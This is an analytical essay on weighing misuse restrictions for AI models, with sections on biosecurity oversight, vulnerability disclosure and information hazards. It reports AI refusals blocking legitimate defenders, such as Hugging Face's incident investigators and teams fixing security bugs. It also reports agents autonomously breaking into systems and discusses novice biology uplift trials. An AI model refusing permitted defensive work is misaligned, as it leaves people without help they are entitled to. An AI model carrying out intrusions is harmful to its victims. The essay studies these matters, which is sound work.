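- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

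"Uses" here means legitimate uses. A restriction's effect on a misuse is the share of the misuse's harm that it prevents, and its effect on a use is the share of the use's value that the user loses.

Suppose people use a model a million times a year for legitimate purposes, with each use worth 1 unit, and misuse it 100 times, with each misuse doing 5,000 units of harm. The legitimate uses are worth 1,000,000 units and the misuses do 500,000 units of harm, so the Value Ratio is 0.5. The developer can choose between a narrow filter and a blunt one. Assume that either filter completely stops whatever it catches, so both effects are 1.

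| | Narrow filter | Blunt filter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses caught | 80% | 80% |
| Uses caught by mistake | 2% | 50% |
| Targetedness Ratio | 40 | 1.6 |
| Score | 20 | 0.8 |
| Harm prevented | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Legitimate value lost | 20,000 | 500,000 |

The score is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a filter does more good than harm if it scores above 1. The narrow filter is clearly worthwhile. The blunt one prevents just as much harm, but the value lawful users lose outweighs that harm.

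Anderljung and Hazell also define the Targetedness Ratio in words, but there they invert the formula, dividing the percentage fall in the value of uses by the percentage fall in harm from misuse. By that definition the narrow filter would score 0.0125 and the blunt one 0.3125, so the filter that blocks half of all lawful use would look better. The formula is the version to use, and it fits their remark that restrictions with little effect on legitimate use have a high ratio.

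These easily overlooked effects can reverse the result. Suppose lawful users whom the blunt filter blocks can prove who they are and get access a day later, losing only a tenth of the value, while no criminal can pass the check. The blunt filter's score then rises from 0.8 to 8. If there is no such check, and three-quarters of the blocked criminals do the same harm with another company's model, the narrow filter's score falls from 20 to 5 and the blunt filter's falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

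### What the score leaves out

An average based on past misuse can miss the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Suppose that, besides the ordinary misuses, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to cause a billion units of harm. This adds a million units to the expected harm, and if the blunt filter is as good at stopping the catastrophe as it is at stopping other misuses, its score rises to 2.4. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, the score hardly changes. Nobody could tell which of these chances was right from a century of records without a catastrophe.

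People therefore have to estimate such chances by judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory work. This is useful, but nobody knows the original risk precisely, so the doubled risk is also uncertain. Anderljung and Hazell say that severe harms deserve more effort to prevent, but their formula contains only averages.

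The formula also gives a single score, but a developer can usually estimate only a range. Because successful criminals don't report what they did, the developer may not know whether people misused its model 50 times or 200. The narrow filter would score at least 10 in either case, but the blunt filter could score anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, so the developer couldn't tell whether to use it. A developer that knows little about misuse can still, with some confidence, adopt narrow restrictions that do little harm.

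Finally, the formula adds everyone's gains and losses together. Lawful users lose 20,000 units under the narrow filter, which hardly matters if each loses an occasional answer. But if the same few security teams make most of the blocked requests, they may lose nearly all the model's benefits. The people they protect lose too, so blocking one request from a hospital's security team may cause a loss of far more than 1 unit. Anderljung and Hazell want such side effects counted, though developers usually make that assessment themselves.

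### Comparing a model with what already exists

The harm that a restriction prevents depends on what wrongdoers could do without the capability. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) around this idea of marginal risk. They asked anyone who warns of a misuse of open-weight models to go through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
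2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model that repeats Wikipedia's information about a pathogen adds little risk by this test. But people could adapt open image models to make sexual pictures of a particular person, which Kapoor and colleagues counted as a new risk. They also graded seven earlier analyses of misuse and found steps missing from several. They concluded that those analyses did not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

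Narayanan and Kapoor drew a stronger conclusion that year in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*. They found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models did, or even more than tools without AI. They made an exception for image generators, because people were already using offshoots of the open model Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of real people. Their conclusion about language models was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but those models could do much less than current ones.

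Developers now use marginal risk to justify releases. In November 2026, Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* on its open-weight model Beam. On a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly, the best result among 13 open models. SecureBio, which reported the comparison, said a score of 31 per cent would beat the median expert. Reflection nevertheless judged Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", partly because other open models were about as capable. Four had scored within a percentage point of Beam on that test.

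This is a fair argument about Beam, since someone who couldn't get it could download one of the others. But each model a developer releases on these grounds becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each add a little risk and truthfully call their contribution small, like Glover's bandits, who each take one bean from every bowl. Although marginal risk is a good test for a single developer, it is therefore a poor one for a government, which can set rules for all ten.

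The comparison also goes out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that people may weaken an open model's safeguards after release by training it further, so an earlier comparison doesn't settle how much harm will follow. The paper adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and experience, and a written test doesn't measure how much of that a model can supply. Many people nevertheless inferred from the result that AI would soon help amateurs make biological weapons.

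Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

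Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without it, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

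When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

The lack of a clear benefit might mean that novices can't learn manual skills from a chatbot, or that the chatbots gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right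 method in their last attempt. As many as 41 per cent of those with a workable plan therefore succeeded, compared with 12 of the original 56, so a lack of manual skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared.

The models had often given wrong advice about these choices, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. People who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory even if they had chosen correctly. But a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger benefit, so the 2025 result does not establish a limit on how much AI can help novices.

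Models already help much more with biology done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about three and a half times. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists 57 novices in that study. It also lists a 2024 exercise in which AI gave 15 teams no significant advantage, and a later trial that found a 2.53-fold benefit from Anthropic's Opus 4. These studies measured different tasks, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

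Reflection ran a smaller trial before it released Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, a stronger open model. An expert gave zero to nine of the Beam plans and eight of the Kimi plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56.

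The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. The many scores of zero do suggest that most novices make no progress in five hours with either model. Reflection treated the person who scored 56 as an outlier, but he deserves more attention because the main worry about biological weapons is a rare success.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users in developing such weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't refute this, since a motivated user might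 know more than a novice and keep trying for longer than eight weeks. But a user might still fail to carry out a model's accurate guidance.

Written tests are also becoming less useful for settling this question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risks. For now, the evidence supports precautions that interfere little with biologists' work, but not refusals to discuss ordinary biology.

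### What criminals have done with models

There are real cases of AI being misused for computer crime. Happe and colleagues reviewed the periodic abuse reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Criminals and groups linked to governments rarely attempted anything new, and mostly used models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages. Some used them to apply for jobs at companies they wanted to infiltrate.

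By the summer of 2026, however, models were carrying out attacks as well as assisting with them. Besides JadePuffer's ransomware operation, there was a case reported by Happe and colleagues in which somebody used an openly published agent to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. Two cases can't show how common such attacks are, but they show that misuse of the security agent is no longer hypothetical.

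The companies' reports probably miss a good deal of misuse, since each company sees only what it detects on its own service. The reports also don't usually establish what the criminals would have managed without AI. Even if AI only saves them time, that can matter a great deal, since a gang that writes its messages ten times as fast can attack many more people. The evidence is strongest for faked sexual pictures, where Grok's users needed no skill and did the harm in public.

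### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning something dangerous. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual pictures from its training data, as OpenAI had done with DALL-E. This approach is especially attractive to open-weight developers because people who download a model can delete its refusals but can't so easily give it knowledge it never had.

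In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested the method by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

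Filtering therefore works best for specialised knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere and that few lawful users need. It is much less promising for preventing a model from finding security flaws, because the model can learn most of that skill from ordinary programming. Beam has about 500 billion parameters, over 70 times as many as the models in the experiment, and a model of that size might infer some of what its developer removed from the training data.

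A filter on training data also can't distinguish between users. It withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from a terrorist, and the developer can't restore it for the researcher by checking her identity. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model and offer it to approved researchers through structured access, but training two large models is expensive.

### Refusals and access checks

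Refusals can at least depend on the request. But any policy for refusing dual-use requests will block some legitimate work and allow some misuse, as the security company Irregular explains in *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024).

On a test of biology questions, Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate among the 13 models. Ten of the others refused fewer than 36 per cent. Beam refused only 2.8 per cent of the harmless requests, so it was about 23 times as likely to refuse a high-risk request as a harmless one. By Anderljung and Hazell's formula, if each refusal fully prevented the requested use, refusing would be worthwhile as long as the harm from misuse exceeded about a twenty-third of the value of legitimate use.

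That is too favourable, for two reasons. The test counts a refusal as a success even for the 149 high-risk requests about legitimate research that somebody could exploit, although a scientist might make such requests. More importantly, anyone can download Beam and train it to stop refusing. The refusals may therefore have almost no effect on a competent wrongdoer, while an honest user who doesn't alter the model still faces them.

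The balance between the two errors can change, however. While developing Beam, Reflection trained a separate model to teach it about safety. In an early version, making this teacher model about five times as large nearly halved wrongful refusals, while its performance on harmful requests fell by only about 3 per cent. Better models may therefore allow narrower restrictions.

A company that runs its model as a service also has options between answering and refusing. Irregular suggests that the company could answer but monitor the user, or answer only after checking who the user is. A provider can also pass risky requests to a different model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Irregular would ask for more proof of identity as requests become more technical. Students and hobbyists need the basics of computer security, which are easy to find elsewhere, so refusing to explain the basics achieves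 little. Fewer people need expert techniques, and most of these people work for known organisations that can pass a check. Irregular would also be more careful about newly published flaws, which many people won't have fixed yet, than about flaws that are years old.

These checks improve the score by reducing what honest users lose. But a criminal may forge documents or take over an approved account, and an independent researcher without a well-known employer may be unable to prove that she is honest. Checks that favour large organisations could also exclude volunteers who maintain widely used free software.

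### When the victim is refused

The agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face left a log of more than 17,000 events. To analyse the log with AI, the company had to submit real attack commands and malicious code to a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Anthropic's Fable and Opus refused "a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

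Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it said would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The refusals therefore seem to have caused Hugging Face some delay and trouble without preventing the investigation.

The company was careful not to treat this as an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it did point out that the attacker followed no usage policy while its own investigators had to follow one. At the time, it didn't know that the agents were OpenAI's and were running without the usual public safeguards. The incident is good evidence that refusals can hinder a victim, but it doesn't show how often they stop a criminal.

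David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports his claim that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. If the claim is right, the refusals left real flaws open for longer and hindered work that defenders should be able to do.

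But his argument applies only to tasks that open-weight models can already do as well. If an open alternative exists, refusing a defender does less damage and refusing an attacker prevents less harm, because both can switch to it. If only one company has the capability, neither can switch, so both effects are larger. Telling attackers from defenders matters most during this period, which usually lasts only months.

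Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a 744-billion-parameter model at short notice, but most hospitals don't. It advised other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. A developer could give hospitals much of the same protection by checking their security teams in advance, so that its filter recognises them during an attack.

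## What norms for dual-use research ask of scientists

A university researcher who finds a better way to train models to find software flaws has no customers to vet, unlike a company that can vet a hospital's security team before answering its questions. She can only decide what to study, what to put in the paper and when to publish it. Biologists and security researchers have argued about these decisions for decades and developed different norms. Biologists often need approval before they start risky work, while people who find flaws in software usually publish them.

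### Asilomar, the Fink report and the flu papers

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments until they had discussed the risks. About 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They drew up voluntary guidelines that matched the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger.

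Scientists had taken on this duty themselves, but their funder soon enforced it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it paid for, and universities set up biosafety committees to apply them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes a draft policy that would replace those guidelines and cover all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research.

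The Asilomar organisers were worried about accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. When a scientist's own bacterium escapes by accident, she is the user, and nobody else has misused her work. Even someone who thinks that only users are responsible for misuse can therefore accept the Asilomar guidelines.

Misuse became a larger concern in 2001, when anthrax mailed to American politicians and journalists killed five people. The same year, Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink responded with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review beforehand, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen to spread. The committee wanted university biosafety committees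 to do the reviews, and scientists and journals, not the government, to decide what to publish. The government also set up a national advisory board, which had no power to forbid anything.

That arrangement had its hardest test in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin sent papers on H5N1 bird flu to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In December the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

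The recommendation left two journals to deal with a risk that NIH had already paid the teams to create. It also depended on a way to send the missing details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them, which nobody managed to set up. In January 2012, flu scientists announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year. In March, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper back to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

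Withholding a paper can slow down someone who wants to copy the work. But by the time a journal receives the paper, the virus exists and several people know how to make it. Withholding the paper also comes too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory.

### Reviewing the work before it starts

In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to look for dual-use risks in the research they funded, and in 2014 it gave universities a formal part in the process. From 2017 a panel in the health department was supposed to review the riskiest proposals. According to Reason (2025), critics complain that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

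*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined these rules. Under it, the scientist leading a project makes the first assessment. A committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution checks that assessment, weighs the risks and benefits, and drafts a plan to limit the risks. The funding agency then decides whether the benefits justify the risks, so the funder also judges how dangerous the research is. If the work might produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, the agency's department reviews it before the agency decides.

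The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), that directed officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means experiments that could cause serious harm to society by making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. It allowed the government to treat a scientist's violation as her employer's, so a university could lose grants over a violation in one laboratory.

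The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The 2024 policy, which took more than fourteen months to replace, let agencies approve some risky experiments if the benefits were large enough. The new policy covers any biological agent, not a fixed list. Borderline proposals go to a single national review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. This partly separates review from funding, although the funding agencies set up the body and still make the final decision.

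Scientists' duties have become heavier. A scientist must state in writing whether her proposal falls into the dangerous or borderline category, and an official at her institution must certify the application under penalty of law. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no danger. If an experiment turns out to be forbidden, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the danger can cost her and her institution their current federal funding and up to five years of future grants. Journals, which were at the centre of the 2012 dispute, are only advised that editors "could consider" a stricter review of risky manuscripts.

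Agencies still have to issue guidance on how to apply the policy. The deadline is 120 days in one passage of the policy and 180 in another, so it falls in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The May 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the projects NIH had flagged were still on hold in September.

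About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it's an odd disease to put at the top of a list of catastrophic risks. By Anderljung and Hazell's standard, the suspension looks poorly targeted. The new review body may release many of the projects, but the policy leaves it unclear whether a large enough medical benefit takes an experiment out of the forbidden category. A footnote says that reviewers should weigh an experiment's medical benefits against the harm it could do.

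Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, said the policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice, Huxiu reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to frighten people away from research on infectious disease altogether. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

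### Publishing a flaw to get it repaired

In the 1990s, people who reported a flaw in a program to its maker often got no reply, or heard from a lawyer. Some of them began publishing everything they knew, sometimes with working code for the attack. Under this practice, called full disclosure, customers learned that they were in danger and the maker had to repair the program or explain why it hadn't, but criminals learned about the flaw on the same day.

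Most security researchers now prefer coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes once a repair is ready or a deadline has passed. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports in the United States, adopted a deadline of 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero adopted one of 90 days in 2014. The finder has a duty to wait for this limited time while the maker meets its own duty to work on a repair. Without a deadline, makers could go back to ignoring reports.

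Biologists can't set a deadline like this. Nobody can issue a repair for the human immune system in 90 days.

AI is also making it harder to decide when to disclose security flaws in software. A published repair shows where the flaw was, and an attacker who compares the old and new versions of a program may be able to work out how to attack people who haven't updated. In Epoch AI's test on Firefox, an open-weight model did this for about $1,000 per release, which suggests that such attacks no longer require much expertise. So when researchers withhold the technical details for a few weeks after a repair, people who are slow to update get less protection than they used to.

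### When publication helps defenders more

AI researchers borrowed many of their arguments about publication from computer security, including in the dispute over OpenAI's decision to hold back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether those arguments also hold for AI. Their example is Grover, a model that a team at the University of Washington built to write fake news and then published. The team reasoned that criminals could easily build such a model, and that people needed to study the attack to prepare defences.

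Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other anyway. Another research group might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to leave this possibility out of their decision. A researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make. This test, a version of the one Glover distrusted, seems too strict when an equivalent paper is already in print. It makes more sense when several groups are about to publish and each is using the others as an excuse. Scientists in one field share journals and conferences, so they have a better chance of agreeing on a rule than competing companies do.

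To misuse a paper, attackers also have to find it and understand it, and it may contain everything they need for an attack or only a small part. Sometimes they can turn a defence into an attack. The Grover team found that when they removed the fake articles their own detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a free copy of the detector could do the same.

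The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply its findings but not to have discovered them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", which depends on what the researcher releases. An original idea helps experts who had nearly found it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help people who couldn't have paid for the training. A researcher can publish the idea without the code, but other people will often then write the code themselves.

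Defenders also gain little from being told what they already know, so a warning is valuable when it reveals a hidden flaw, not an obvious misuse. The benefit of a warning depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to get everyone to adopt it. The last two factors vary greatly between fields.

| What somebody publishes | Is there a good defence? | What does it take to spread it? |
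|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, within weeks | An automatic update |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Giving up master keys | New locks, building by building |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes a vaccine, but HIV still has none | Vaccinating whole populations |
| How to enrich uranium | Hardly any | Shelters, which enrichment research does nothing to improve |
| How to imitate a voice | Not trusting voices | A change of habit by everyone with a telephone |

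Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse belongs in the last row. AI systems imitate human behaviour, so attackers can use them to exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals used a generated voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody wants to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on private calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers as fake.

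They also point out that the defenders are often large technology companies whose own AI researchers could probably have made the discovery without the paper, while a small gang of fraudsters probably couldn't have. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they count only the effects on security. A paper that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

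The conclusion needs some revision now that models can find flaws in software. When a model finds a flaw, the model's user can report it to the program's maker, and coordinated disclosure works as it always has. But the university researcher's training method will help people find flaws in thousands of programs, so there is no single maker to warn. The nearest equivalent would be for her to let the people who maintain widely used software run the method first, and to publish it after they've had time to make repairs. She would need a computing budget for that, and probably a funder willing to wait for the paper.

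### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm, either directly or by helping someone cause it. Several of his categories matter for dual-use research. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard. The idea that something is possible can be a hazard even without the details, as it was when physicists realised that splitting uranium might produce a bomb. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public, and the harm comes from pointing them out to the wrong people.

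In the flu dispute, the advisory board wanted to remove the data, but newspapers had already reported the idea that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. A public argument about whether something is too dangerous to publish also creates an attention hazard, because it shows everyone where to look. Even a scientist who only wants a second opinion has to tell at least one more person. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy directs scientists to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks but defines neither, so it gives them little help.

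### Ten groups and one mistake

Suppose ten groups have independently made the same dangerous discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With twenty groups, that chance rises to about 88 per cent.

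Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can happen even if no group is careless or malicious, because when any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to whichever group underestimates the danger most. The calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they rely on the same evidence and had similar training, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken publication is between 10 and 65 per cent.

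The simplest remedy is for the groups to talk before any of them acts, in case one knows something that the others have missed. If they can't talk, a group can still correct its own judgement. If it alone wants to publish, it should suspect that it has underestimated the danger, just as the winner of an auction should suspect that she has overpaid because every other bidder valued the item less.

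The groups can also agree to defer to a vote or to an appointed body. If publication requires six votes out of ten, the chance of a mistaken publication in the example falls from 65 per cent to about 1 in 7,000.

However, deference can suppress useful dissent. Suppose publishing a paper would do good, but each of ten groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If every group has a veto, the chance that at least one blocks the paper is 65 per cent. A majority vote would almost always avoid this mistake, as well as the opposite mistake of publishing dangerous work, but only if the groups err independently, and people with a common interest don't. In the 1990s many software makers preferred to keep flaws quiet, and researchers who found flaws and deferred to them would have left customers exposed. When the security researcher Matt Blaze published the master-key weakness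 in 2003, locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some of them may have been right that it would help burglars, but they also had a commercial interest in the locks they sold.

A lone dissenter should therefore ask who makes up the majority. She has good reason to defer if it includes the people who would suffer from a mistake, but much less if it consists mainly of people who would have to pay for repairs. She should also remember that she can publish later but can't withdraw a paper that people have already copied. That is a reason to wait if delay would do little harm, but a poor one if attackers are already using the flaw.

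### The drug company that asked the question

Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland runs a conference every two years on how new science might affect chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals considered how somebody might misuse their drug discovery model. When they tried it, the model generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. It predicted that thousands of these were at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX, according to Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*. Urbina told Scientific American that it was "a little surreal" how much the work resembled his ordinary job (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*).

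Urbina and Ekins published the result in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They hadn't made any of the molecules or published the list, but they wrote that deleting the molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to generate them again. They admitted that they had spent years designing drugs on computers without seriously considering misuse, and thought that others in their field hadn't either. They wanted companies to train their staff and agree on a code of conduct, universities to teach science students about misuse, and researchers to have somewhere to report a worrying discovery. They also favoured structured access to models like theirs.

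King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a wake-up call for the industry. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the alarm was unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is a fair point about marginal risk, since someone who wants to poison people doesn't need a new molecule. But the paper's conclusion about its authors' duties doesn't depend on the size of the added risk. They had never asked an obvious question about their own product, though answering it took them less than a day.

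Publishing the answer was itself an information hazard, mostly because it could draw malicious people's attention to the idea. The researchers first discussed it at a meeting of people who work on weapons control, which is roughly what is recommended for avoiding the unilateralist's curse. They also seem to have judged the audience correctly, since drug designers had more to learn from the warning than poisoners did.

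### The norms and the three positions

People who hold only users responsible for misuse can most easily accept full disclosure of security flaws, because they blame the criminal for an attack, not the person who described the flaw. But the security researchers who practised full disclosure argued that publication left fewer people exposed in the long run, and rarely that the attacks were not their concern. By arguing this, they accepted a duty to prevent misuse, which Bridgman said scientists didn't have.

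Coordinated disclosure fits shared responsibility almost exactly. The person who finds a flaw can foresee that criminals will use it, and waiting 90 days before publishing is little trouble for her. The maker can repair the program. The 2026 policy is harder to fit. A penalty for overlooking an obvious danger punishes ordinary negligence. If the government also penalises scientists who could not have recognised the danger, the policy comes closer to Floridi's default of full responsibility, with the same risk that people will avoid useful work.

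The American rules for biology resemble the third position, in which public authorities set the limits, but the government acts mainly as a funder. It can refuse to fund research, but it only strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money for biology to follow the rules. It also relies on scientists to recognise dangerous experiments, because they know more about their own work than any official does. Self-reporting with random audits is a reasonable answer to the objection that regulators know too little. A similar arrangement might work for AI developers if auditors could examine the models.

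The unilateralist's curse gives everyone a reason not to leave the decision to whoever is most confident, but it doesn't follow that the state should decide. A professional body or a group of rival laboratories could decide instead, provided that the confident ones agree to be bound.

### Applying the rules to AI

The U.S. Government's 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee computer models, including AI, that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen. This oversight was voluntary, but the policy applied regardless of who funded the work, and it also encouraged institutions to consider how to share the results and data responsibly. The 2026 policy is less demanding. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a country or organisation that the government considers a concern takes part. The restrictions begin when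 a scientist proposes to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. A group of officials will monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy gives it no power to stop anything, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) indicates.

Urbina's experiment would fall outside this policy, because nobody went into a laboratory.

There is a good case for drawing the line there. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and most people who design proteins or study viral genomes on computers are trying to cure diseases. But a grant condition on laboratory work restrains only scientists who apply for grants. If a university publishes the weights of a model that designs pathogens, someone who uses it to make one won't submit the work for government review. For biological AI models, as for the flu papers, some of the review has to happen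 before publication to be useful.

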